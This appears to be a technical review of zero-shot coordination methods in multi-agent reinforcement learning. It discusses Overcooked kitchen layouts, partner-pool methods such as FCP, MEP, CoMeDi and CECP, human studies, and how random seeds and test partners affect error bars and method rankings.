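With the stubborn partner, PopGen scores four times as high as FCP. With the accommodating partner, both get the maximum score and CoMeDi comes last. A cooperator that always goes to the same landmark does perfectly well if its partner follows it.

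This doesn't happen in every game. In Teiletche and colleagues' foraging game, one partner heads for the food that its teammate can reach most easily. The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.26 with this partner and 0.27 with one that heads for the nearest food. The players also have to time their actions, so choosing a convenient target isn't enough.

Neural test partners fall between these extremes. Even frozen partners can react within a game, and how well they do so depends on their training. Each ZSC-Eval partner trained with a single teammate, so its training did little to teach it to adapt to others. A rival method's cooperator trained with a whole pool of partners, so it may do some of the adapting when paired with the tested cooperator.

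People also learn from one game to the next. Each participant in Wang and colleagues' study played 14 games, and by the last one they knew the controls, the kitchens and something about how artificial partners behave. Randomising the order stops this practice from favouring one method, but the average score still reflects some experience with the task. A cooperator that confuses beginners could therefore do better in the study than it would with people playing for the first time.

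Partners who adapt are a particular problem for CooT because it consults a record of earlier games with the same partner. That record can become outdated if the partner changes strategy, as a person might, perhaps in response to CooT itself. Wang, Chuang and colleagues also tested what happens when the partner changes suddenly and found that CooT remained stable. Two players who keep adjusting to each other face a different problem, because each can undo the other's changes.

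An experimenter could measure how much the partner's adaptation contributes to the score by recording each person's first and last games with each cooperator. If scores rise steeply with a poor cooperator but stay flat with a good one, people are compensating for the poor cooperator. An easier way to estimate this would be to test the same cooperators with two versions of each scripted partner, one that keeps to its own plan and one that adapts to the cooperator.

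### How researchers chose test partners in 2026

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses ZSC-Eval's selection method for games in which each player sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The paper's own method, PIP, estimates where a hidden partner is and what the partner will do next.

For a cooking game called Burrito, the candidates came from nine preferences in three groups of three. Each preference is either a like or a dislike, so each group has 8 combinations and the three groups give 24 candidates. For Overcooked, 60 candidates came from ZSC-Eval's list of preferences. The final set for each game was the 12 candidates whose best responses gave the largest determinant.

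They changed two details of the procedure. Before comparing the best responses, they divided each event count by the highest count for that event, so that frequent events would not outweigh rare ones. They also tested only finished agents, without ZSC-Eval's half-skilled checkpoints, so their results are weaker evidence about play with less capable partners. Each cooperator played ten games with each partner, five from each starting position.

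Yang and colleagues took their training partners from MEP and kept the behaviour-preferring agents out of every stage of cooperator training. This separation is stricter than in *CooT*, where the training and test partners come from one group. However, 12 of the 24 Burrito candidates end up in the test, so selection has less influence than it does when choosing up to 30 partners from as many as 194.

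Yang and colleagues also used two other kinds of partner. In a mining game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, they tested with the three bots supplied with it. Using ready-made bots prevents researchers from choosing partners that suit their method, but three bots cover few ways of playing, and one of these is a "defector" rather than a cooperative partner. The team also had 66 people play Burrito with PIP and two other methods, GAMMA and GOAT. PIP had the highest average reward with all three kinds of partner, and people ranked it first most often.

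Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested their cooperators in four ways: in cross-play within a method, in cross-play between methods, with a human-imitating model and with 40 people. Their method, SBC, creates varied partners by penalising them for entering certain situations, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen, so they have to find another way to do the job.

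The between-method test paired each cooperator with agents from the other methods and left same-method pairings out of the average. As in the example with A, B and C, this tends to understate the lead of a strong method. SBC still had the highest average. CEC couldn't be included because its agents read the game in an incompatible format, which is a practical limit on any test that mixes methods.

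The human study covered seven methods in all five classic kitchens, so each person played 35 one-minute games, without knowing which method they were playing with. SBC scored highest in every kitchen, both with people and with the human-imitating model, while the earlier methods did well only in some. SBC also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and players rated its games the smoothest.

SBC ranked first in all four tests, so its lead doesn't depend on one choice of partner, unlike COLE's in Counter Circuit. The order of the methods below it may be less stable. Kang and colleagues report the between-method score for every pairing, so readers can exclude any group of partners and recalculate the ranking.

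## How the kitchen layout or game changes the result

The value of a partner pool depends on how many conventions the game allows. If a kitchen layout allows only one good strategy, separate training runs will all converge on it, and extra partners will add little.

### How much the classic kitchens leave to choice

If a kitchen has *K* equally common conventions, two independent runs match with probability 1/*K*. If matching pairs earn the full self-play score and clashing pairs earn nothing, the cross-play score should equal the self-play score with one convention, half of it with two and a third of it with three.

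Gessler and colleagues measured both scores in the five classic Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten self-play agents in each kitchen and averaged the results of each pairing over 500 games.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Cross-play as a share of self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 99% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 100% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 45% |
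| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 69% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 36% |

The simple model fits some of these figures surprisingly well. In Coordination Ring, cooks can go round the loop in either direction, and cross-play is a little under half of self-play. Counter Circuit adds a third option, passing onions over the counter, and cross-play there is about a third of self-play. In both kitchens, the averages combine pairs that do as well as in self-play with pairs that deliver almost nothing, as the model assumes.

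The gap is also larger in layouts where the partners are more varied. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* scores how differently eight partners act in the same situations, with 0 meaning they all act alike. FCP's partners scored 0.384 in Coordination Ring, 0.377 in Counter Circuit, 0.281 in Forced Coordination, 0.261 in Cramped Room and 0.242 in Asymmetric Advantages. The gaps in the table follow the same order, although a different team trained the agents in the table.

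But the partners in Asymmetric Advantages still vary almost two-thirds as much as those in Coordination Ring, and the gap in Asymmetric Advantages is zero. Most of the differences between its partners must be harmless, so a cooperator in that kitchen would learn little more from a more varied pool.

None of this proves that clashing conventions cause the gaps. A cook that freezes whenever its partner does something unexpected would get similar scores, even if the two could easily have worked together.

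### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

Conventions cannot clash in the guessing game with numbered bulbs, which Gessler and colleagues call the Button Game. Yet when they trained ten pairs of agents by self-play, each with an Alice who pressed buttons and a Bob who guessed, the agents failed with partners from other pairs. Another Bob, trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random, guessed perfectly with all ten Alices.

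Conventions would conflict if the rules let Alice light any bulb for any animal. One Alice might use the first bulb for a cat and another for a dog. Bob could then see every bulb a thousand times in training and still not know what a new Alice meant by it.

To find out which problem Overcooked poses, the researchers gave self-play agents experience of unfamiliar situations without training them with unfamiliar partners. They call the procedure state augmentation:

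1. Ten agents play one another in every pairing.
2. The program saves every tenth moment of those games in a shared store.
3. Each agent trains with copies of itself, but every game starts from a moment drawn at random from the store.
4. The program empties the store and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all.

The total amount of training is the same as in ordinary self-play.

| Kitchen | Gap, ordinary self-play | Gap, state augmentation | Self-play, state augmentation | Cross-play, state augmentation |
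|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores doubled in Coordination Ring and more than doubled in Counter Circuit, and no pairing failed completely any more. The paper concludes that the gaps come mostly from unfamiliar situations and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

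Theory gives good reason to expect this, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Even without a history of its partner's signals, a capable agent could work out at any moment every good way for the two of them to continue. The pair would fail only if they chose incompatible plans at the same moment, as when two cooks step towards the same wall.

The conclusion fits Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappears, better than the other two kitchens. The gaps there are 71 points, or more than three soups a game, and 44 points, or about two soups. In both kitchens, the agents still lose roughly a quarter of their self-play score when they change partners. Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring may reflect skill, because only some of the augmented agents found a faster way of working that earned about 300 points. But if the faster way works only when both cooks know it, it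 is also a convention.

The procedure also doesn't cleanly separate the two causes, because the starting moments come from games between different agents. A saved moment from Coordination Ring might show both cooks halfway round the loop, heading clockwise. An agent that prefers anticlockwise would find it easiest to continue clockwise from there, so it could learn its partner's convention without training with that partner. All ten agents also draw on the same store of saved moments, which could push them towards the same habits, and the test then pairs them with the agents whose games filled that store.

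A cleaner version would fill the store with games from ten other agents or with randomly arranged kitchens. If the gaps shrank just as much, unfamiliar situations would be the better explanation.

A small gap can also be misleading. Cramped Room has almost no gap, but Gessler and colleagues found that people could easily confuse Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration agents there. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. Cross-play would not reveal this weakness, because independent self-play agents rarely leave plates lying around.

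### Kitchens that require a signal

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with more situations would not be enough to coordinate with a new partner. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, the order changes from game to game, and a wrong soup can lose the team 20 points. In the new kitchens, only one cook can see the order, so the other needs a way to learn it.

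The kitchens come in three kinds, each with a smaller and a larger version. In the first, the informed cook can give up points to press a button that displays the order to both cooks. In the second, the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct and can work out a signal as they play, but they have no button. In the third, they have neither the button nor the feedback, so the uninformed cook must infer the order from what the informed cook puts in the pot.

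Self-play agents scored about 145 to 194 points with their own training partners. Many had developed private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. The table gives the cross-play scores. Other-Play, the third method, shuffles the ingredients' labels during training so agents cannot base signals on them.

| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | FCP |
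|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button, small | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Button, large | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Delivery feedback, small | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Delivery feedback, large | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Inference from actions, small | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Inference from actions, large | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

These kitchens test something that most of the classic ones don't. Agents trained with state augmentation scored much lower in cross-play than in self-play here. In the small button kitchen, for example, they earned 156 points in self-play and −17 in cross-play.

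The ranking also reverses between kitchens. FCP comes first in the four kitchens with a button or delivery feedback and last in the two without either. Its last place in the small inference kitchen may have little to do with conventions, because it had barely learned to cook there, earning only 22 points even when playing with its own copy. The researchers used a fairly small partner pool and suggest FCP might do better with a larger one. Scores also vary so much between pairings that the narrower leads, such as FCP's 6 against Other-Play's −3, mean little.

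### Kitchens that separate the methods

In some kitchens, good and poor methods score nearly the same. In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues found that their seven methods scored much alike in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even plain self-play did well. In both kitchens a wall separates the cooks, so they share few resources and can't block each other's path. Scores differed more in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where the cooks share the floor and all the equipment.

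The researchers tested this explanation by adding kitchens that require more interaction. In Bothway Coordination, a variant of Forced Coordination, both cooks can reach onions and pots, so they can divide the work in more ways. In Blocked Corridor, a passage wide enough for one cook connects the two halves of the kitchen. The differences between methods were larger in both new kitchens.

They grew again when the researchers added recipes to three of the older kitchens, with up to five soups made from onions and tomatoes. These are also the kitchens where larger pools clearly helped. Partners have more to agree on in them, because a cook who drops a tomato into a pot its partner meant for onion soup can spoil the order.

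A kitchen's difficulty depends partly on the software and the test, as well as on the layout. In Forced Coordination, plain self-play does well in ZSC-Eval but loses 61 points in cross-play in Gessler and colleagues' experiment. The two studies use different test partners and measures. ZSC-Eval's version of the game also rules out some useless actions, such as repeatedly walking into a counter, and this could prevent the freezing that ruins games between strangers.

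Across ZSC-Eval's 27 combinations of kitchen and pool size, FCP, TrajeDi and COLE each finished in every position from first to last, while HSP never finished lower than fifth. Changes in pool size account for some of this variation, but a paper that tested only one or two kitchens could have ranked FCP almost anywhere.

Averaging over the five classic kitchens can hide large differences between methods. If one method leads another by 40 points in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit and ties in the other three, its average lead is only 16. Adding more kitchens where the methods tie would shrink that lead further.

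Wang and colleagues also tested the methods in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, on a drill in which three attackers try to score against one defender and a goalkeeper. Plain self-play reached a BR-Prox of only 0.20. The five methods with partner pools scored between 0.75 and 0.81, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals all overlap. Some preparation for new partners clearly helps in this drill, but we can't tell from these results which pool is best. The pools were small, with nine partners for most methods, and there were only three training seeds.

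### Why two studies disagree about human data

Researchers can also train a cooperator by pairing it with a model that imitates recorded human play. Strouse and colleagues compared this method with FCP in 2021. When paired with people, FCP agents made more deliveries on average across the five classic kitchens and did at least as well in each one.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, found the opposite. They recruited 80 people to play one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, which has the same basic layout but offers both onion and tomato soup. The table gives the average reward in games with people, leaving out the versions that used GAMMA, the paper's method for generating additional partners.

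| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26.24 | 34.35 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.87 | 27.11 |
| MEP pool | 76.19 | 64.02 |
| Model of human play | 53.51 | 85.26 |

The model of human play produced about twice FCP's score in Counter Circuit and two and a half times FCP's score in the new, more complex kitchen. It beat all three simulated pools in the new kitchen, but in Counter Circuit MEP scored 23 points higher.

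An extra recipe can change which method scores higher. CoMeDi scored more than twice as high as FCP in Counter Circuit but lower than FCP in Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes, because CoMeDi's partners never learned to use them. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook can leave a pot in a state from which the pair cannot recover. CoMeDi discourages such states, so it avoided having both kinds of partner in one pool.

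The choice of kitchen can't fully explain why the 2021 and 2024 results differ, because both include Counter Circuit. Several other things changed as well:

| | 2021 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchens played with people | Five classic kitchens | Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter |
| FCP pool | 32 runs, 96 policies | 8 runs, 24 policies |
| Recorded human games per kitchen | 5, each of 1,200 steps | 15 of about 1,200 steps in Counter Circuit; 38 of about 400 in the new kitchen |
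| Rival methods without human data | Self-play, population play | MEP, CoMeDi |
| Cooperator's training | 1 billion steps | 100 million steps with simulated partners, 150 million with the human model |

FCP's smaller pool in 2024 probably lowered its score, but not by half. In the original FCP paper, cutting the pool from 32 training runs to eight reduced deliveries with the human proxy from 10.6 to 9.1 a game, a loss of 14 per cent. That figure is an average over five kitchens, and the loss in Counter Circuit alone could be larger.

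The human model was probably weaker in 2021. Strouse and colleagues built the practice partner from only half of their recordings, about 3,000 time steps per kitchen, and kept the rest for the human proxy. They also report that their imitation agents performed worse than Carroll and colleagues' in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. The 2021 comparison may therefore have understated the value of human data in the one kitchen used in both experiments.

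Liang and colleagues had several times as much human play for Counter Circuit. The amount they had for the new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, is less clear, because another appendix to the paper lists 11 training recordings for it and 37 for Counter Circuit. If 11 is right, the human model did best in the kitchen with the fewest recordings, which would strengthen the case for human data in complex kitchens.

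To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train FCP with the full 32 runs and the human model with all the available recordings, give both the same training time, and test both with people in all six kitchens. Until then, the two experiments are best read as comparisons of particular pools with particular human models.

### Training in many kitchens

All the cooperators discussed so far trained and played in the same kitchen. The 2022 experiments on co-trained populations also varied the number of training levels (maps), using 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For each number, the researchers ran self-play training ten times and tested the agents on 100 new levels.

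Agents that had trained on more levels did better on new ones. With about 1,000 training levels, the difference between scores on familiar and new levels had almost vanished in all four games. In Overcooked, agents scored highest on their training levels when they had trained on an intermediate number of them. A moderate variety of kitchens may stop an agent from memorising a routine, while a very large number may give it less practice in each.

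Those results mainly concern new kitchens, but training in varied kitchens could also help agents work with new partners. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), a method from 2025, trains one self-play agent in a stream of generated kitchens, with the onions, pots and serving points in different places each time. The agent trains only with a copy of itself, yet it coordinates with people better than ordinary self-play agents do. A plausible reason is that the changing layouts prevent it from relying on a fixed route, so it has to pay attention to where its partner is going. It also encounters many more situations, a benefit that state augmentation provides within a single kitchen.

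*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* adds a partner pool to this scheme, a method named cross-environment co-play (CECP). The pool contains 18 policies, three checkpoints from each of six self-play agents, and each agent was trained across many kitchens. The cooperator then trains with these frozen partners in generated kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

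A simple foraging game gives the clearest evidence that training in many environments is not enough. Two players earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. When the goals were in new places, ordinary self-play and FCP agents failed. CEC agents succeeded with a familiar partner, but when the partner was also new, they scored only about half as much as CECP agents. Moving the goals does not determine which one the players should choose, so separately trained CEC agents can still form different conventions.

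In Overcooked, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi trained separately in each of the five classic kitchens, while CEC and CECP did not train in any of them. CECP still had the highest average cross-play score over those five. In another 100 kitchens that were new to every method, the single-kitchen agents failed and CECP again beat CEC.

The team also had 73 people play with agents from six methods, each person in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP earned the highest average reward in both kitchens, and players rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. The two kitchens are a sensible choice for comparing methods because they are among the three classic kitchens with large gaps between self-play and cross-play.

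CECP's behaviour suggests one way the partner pool helped. In one situation from Coordination Ring, the closer pot holds one onion and the farther pot holds two. With a well-trained partner, a CECP agent tends to drop its onion in the closer pot and leave the partner to finish it. With a beginner, it is more likely to carry the onion to the fuller pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

CECP's lead over the other pool methods probably owes more to experience of many kitchens than to a more varied pool. On the measure of how differently partners act, its pool averaged 0.299 over the five classic kitchens, compared with 0.309 for FCP, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi.

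CECP's lead over CEC is harder to attribute because CECP adds both a partner pool and a prediction task. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores, and CEC's developers had earlier tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens using standard networks, without good results. Training CEC with the prediction task but no partner pool would show how much the partners contribute.

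## Random seeds and error bars

Training the same method twice in the same kitchen produces two cooperators with different scores. If one method leads another by 20 points, it may be better or it may have had luckier runs. Error bars help readers judge which is more likely, but a zero-shot coordination score has four sources of chance, and many error bars cover only one or two of them:

- **The training pool.** Other seeds would have produced partners with other conventions.
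- **The cooperator.** A new training seed would have produced a different one, even from the same pool.
- **The test partners.** Another group of strangers might have been easier or harder to work with.
- **The episodes.** The same pair can score differently from game to game, because agents often choose their actions partly at random.

### A model of the error

Suppose an experimenter trains *S* cooperators, each with its own pool, and tests all of them with the same *P* partners for *E* episodes per pairing. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of the overall average is then

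$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cooperator}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{partner}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{SP}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{SPE}$$

Cooperator variance measures how much training runs differ in quality, and partner variance measures how much some partners are easier for all cooperators to work with. Interaction variance measures the effect of particular pairings, such as a cooperator and a partner who both happen to pass on the left. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies a model of the same form to agents in small grid worlds, with maps in place of partners.

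The table applies the formula to invented variances of 400 for cooperators, 1,600 for partners, 900 for the interaction and 900 for episodes. The standard error is the square root of the total.

| Cooperators | Partners | Episodes per pairing | Cooperator term | Partner term | Interaction term | Episode term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 80 | 400 | 45 | 4.5 | 23.0 |
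| 5 | 4 | 1,000 | 80 | 400 | 45 | 0.0 | 22.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 400 | 11 | 1.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 9 | 0.9 | 13.0 |

Playing a hundred times as many episodes barely changes the standard error, because the number of episodes appears only in the last term. Testing with five times as many partners cuts it by more than 40 per cent. A large number of games can therefore make a result look more precise than it is. Yang and colleagues play 120 games per evaluation, but with 12 partners, so the partner term is divided by 12, not 120.

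The partner term matters only for claims about unfamiliar partners in general. If a paper claims only that a method works better with four particular scripted cooks, the choice of cooks adds no error. The formula also assumes that the experimenter drew the partners at random from a larger group, and four cooks written by hand are not a random sample.

### When two methods share test partners

An easy partner raises the scores of both methods, so testing them with the same partners removes this effect from the difference between their scores. In the first row of the table, the standard error of the difference would be 32.5 if each method had its own partners and 16.1 if they shared them. Sharing partners also makes adding cooperators more useful than adding partners. With shared partners, going from five cooperators to 20 per method lowers the standard error to 8.0, while going from four partners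 to 20 lowers it only to 13.4.

Testing two methods with the same partners reduces the variance of the comparison only if partners that are easy for one method are also easy for the other. Differences in how well each method suits particular partners don't cancel, and they can include a preference shared by all of a method's cooperators, which training more of them would not average out. Across Teiletche and colleagues' four scripted cooks, PopGen's average scores correlate almost perfectly with those of the self-play pool (above 0.99) but hardly at all with CoMeDi's (−0.01), which is why its lead over CoMeDi depends so heavily on the choice of cooks. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that sharing random seeds between alternatives in an economic simulation also reduces variance only when the outcomes are positively correlated.

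### When every cooperator shares one pool

Building a pool takes a lot of compute, so an experimenter may build only one and train every cooperator with it. This adds the variance between pools to the total variance, and training more cooperators doesn't reduce it. The error bars don't include it either, because the experiment has only one pool.

This hidden error could be large in the landmark game. Teiletche and colleagues' five self-play pools covered four, three, three, three and one of the four landmarks. If cooperators learn to meet partners at exactly the landmarks in their training pool, and test partners choose each of the four equally often, the cooperators' average rewards would be 2.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 out of a maximum of 2. The mean is 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.55. An experimenter who built only the last pool and trained five cooperators with it would get 0.5 every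 time, with a standard deviation of zero.

An experiment from another part of machine learning suggests this concern is realistic. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three independent draws of training data with eight training seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance, and the rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs. A partner pool is also a kind of training data, but nobody has published the same breakdown for Overcooked.

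Some researchers redraw the pool. Teiletche and colleagues generated five new pools for each size in their pool-size experiment, and Hammond and colleagues repeated their Hanabi training with different splits of the available agents. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they rebuilt the pools in ZSC-Eval for each seed.

Kang and colleagues trained ten FCP cooperators. They describe a pool of ten self-play runs with three checkpoints each, but don't say whether the cooperators shared this pool or each had its own. In four of the five classic kitchens, the FCP cooperators scored slightly higher in cross-play than in self-play, for example 107 against 103 in Counter Circuit. We would expect this if all ten had practised with the same partners and learned the same conventions, but separate pools with good coverage could produce the same result. If the pool was shared, FCP's cross-play score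 overstates how well its cooperators would work with those trained on a different pool.

### A worst-case lead over five runs

PopGen's worst-case reward in Overcooked was 31.2 ± 44.6, against 11.2 ± 0.5 for CoMeDi, the next best method. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over five runs. PopGen's lead is 20.0, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{44.6^2}{5}+\frac{0.5^2}{5}}\approx 20$$

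The lead is about as large as its standard error. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −35 to 75, so these runs do not show that either method is better. If the true lead is 20 and the spread is typical, an experimenter would need about 40 runs of each method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

Even that interval is only approximate, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and one or two very good runs probably account for much of PopGen's average. Two invented sets of runs show how much the summary leaves out:

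| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 96 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| Set B | 111 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 31.2 | 44.6 |

The method fails completely in three of the five runs in set A but in none of those in set B, where four runs are about as good as CoMeDi's. If the five scores were printed, readers choosing between the methods could see which set is closer to the truth.

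A worst-case score over a few partners is noisy for another reason, which is that it depends on one partner per run, so luck doesn't average out across partners. It also tends to be too low. Suppose a cooperator's long-run average is exactly 50 with each of four partners, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 because it comes from a limited number of episodes. The lowest of the four estimates will be about 40 on average, and with 20 such partners it will be about 31. Playing more episodes reduces this bias. But even with perfect estimates, a larger test set is more likely to include a difficult partner, so worst-case scores from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

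The same calculation applies to PopGen's average rewards in all four games that Teiletche and colleagues tested. In predator-prey, either of two hunters can catch a rabbit alone, but they must cooperate to catch a stag, which is worth more.

| Game | PopGen | Best rival | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.70 ± 0.56 | CoMeDi, 1.56 ± 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Foraging | 0.87 ± 0.07 | Self-play pool, 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
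| Predator-prey | 1.59 ± 0.08 | MEP, 1.30 ± 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Overcooked | 120.9 ± 59.3 | CoMeDi, 86.3 ± 31.5 | 34.6 | 30.0 |

With five runs of each method, a lead must be about 2.5 times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the predator-prey lead is that large. Teiletche and colleagues also describe the foraging lead as clear, but it is less than twice its standard error. PopGen comes first in all four games, which is some evidence in its favour, but not strong evidence about any single game other than predator-prey.

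### Three seeds of football

For lack of computing power, Wang and colleagues limited their football drill to three training seeds. These are the full BR-Prox results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Method | BR-Prox | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| HSP | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| MEP | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
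| E3T | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.24 |

Self-play is clearly worse, since three unlucky seeds are unlikely to explain the large gap between its interval and the next one. The intervals of the five methods with partner pools overlap, so they give no good reason to prefer any of these methods. E3T falls in between, with an interval that lies just below TrajeDi's but overlaps those of the other four methods with pools.

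Two 95 per cent intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a difference, so E3T may well be worse than HSP or FCP too. For TrajeDi and COLE, the overlap is so large that a direct test would be unlikely to find a difference. If their intervals mainly reflect differences between seeds, about 17 seeds per method would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.06.

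The intervals may also be too narrow. Each cooperator played 1,680 episodes in 168 line-ups, but all the line-ups drew on the same six test partners. An interval that treats line-ups as independent would understate how much the scores could change with a different set of six partners.

### What published error bars cover

The table compares recent experiments. "Runs" are independently trained cooperators per method.

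| Experiment | Runs | Test partners | What the error bar covers | New pool for each run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, simulated partners | 10 | Cooperators from other seeds and other methods | Standard deviation across training seeds | Not stated |
| Teiletche and colleagues, pool sizes | 5 per size | 4 scripted | Standard error over runs | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, Overcooked | 5 | 20 or 30 generated | 95% interval | Not stated |
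| Wang and colleagues, football | 3 | 6 generated | 95% interval | Not stated |
| Hammond and colleagues, Hanabi | 10 to 13 | 2 to 12 held-out agents | Standard error across training splits | Yes, from the same 12 or 13 agents |
| *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* | Not stated in the main text | 10, or 25 in the pool-size test | 95% interval over evaluation seeds | Not stated |

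Evaluation seeds, in the last row, control the chance events in the test games. Repeating the games with new evaluation seeds measures the episode term, which is usually the easiest to shrink. Error bars based only on these repeats could be tiny even if retraining the cooperator would reverse the result.

The symbol ± also has more than one meaning, sometimes within a single paper. Teiletche and colleagues give standard deviations for worst-case rewards but standard errors for rewards with each partner. PopGen's score with the cook that fetches a dish and serves varies more than its worst-case score, even though the two are reported as 53 ± 29 and 31.2 ± 44.6, because the standard error of 29 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 65. Readers also need to know what the ranges in a table represent before they interpret overlaps, such as those in the Hanabi pool-size results.

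*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against reporting standard errors, because they amount to confidence intervals with a low confidence level. It recommends a confidence interval for claims about a method's average. For claims about individual agents, it suggests a tolerance interval, which is meant to contain a stated share of all runs. Someone who plans to train and use a single cooperator needs the tolerance interval, because a method with an excellent average can still produce a bad agent.

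In human studies, people replace the test partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested TALENTS with 119 participants and found a significantly higher team score than with either baseline. Its error bars show one standard error. Kang and colleagues' human study used agents from five training seeds per method. Recruiting more people shrinks the partner and interaction terms but does not reduce the cooperator term. A very small *p*-value from such a study can therefore be good evidence that other people would get similar results with these agents, but it is weaker evidence of how newly trained agents would perform.

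### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on the size of the difference and the spread between runs. If two methods have the same standard deviation σ between runs and their true scores differ by Δ, the usual formula for the number of runs per method is

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works out how many runs are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If σ, the spread between training runs, is 0.05, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 16 runs, 0.03 takes 44 and 0.02 takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The guide warns that using the spread between test games as σ would make the answer meaningless.

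Large differences need far fewer seeds. In Counter Circuit, Kang and colleagues' SBC scored 168 ± 32 in cross-play and FCP scored 107 ± 17, with ten seeds each. The lead of 61 is about five times its standard error. That standard error is approximate because each cooperator appears in many of the pairings, but SBC would still be clearly ahead if the true value were considerably larger.

With very few runs, the estimate of σ is unreliable, so intervals have to be wider. If scores are normally distributed, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.3 standard errors either side of the mean with ten runs, 2.8 with five and 4.3 with three. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured this effect using 20 training seeds in each of eight environments. On average, the half-width of the interval fell from about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22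 per cent with five. With three seeds, the order of the methods was still unclear. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5 per cent of the mean in the easiest environments but still 30 per cent in the hardest.

In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer explained how to choose the number of runs for common statistical tests and showed that the tests' error rates can be wrong when their assumptions fail. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed the stratified bootstrap, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. It resamples each task's runs with replacement, recalculates the overall score, repeats this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. They recommend the interquartile mean as the overall score, and Wang and colleagues later adopted it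 for BR-Prox.

In a test of confidence intervals built by resampling, one algorithm was trained hundreds of times, and intervals were computed from small samples of those runs. The intervals were good with ten runs but too narrow with three. This is expected because resampling cannot produce a score outside the range of the existing runs, and with three runs, one resample in nine is the same run repeated three times.

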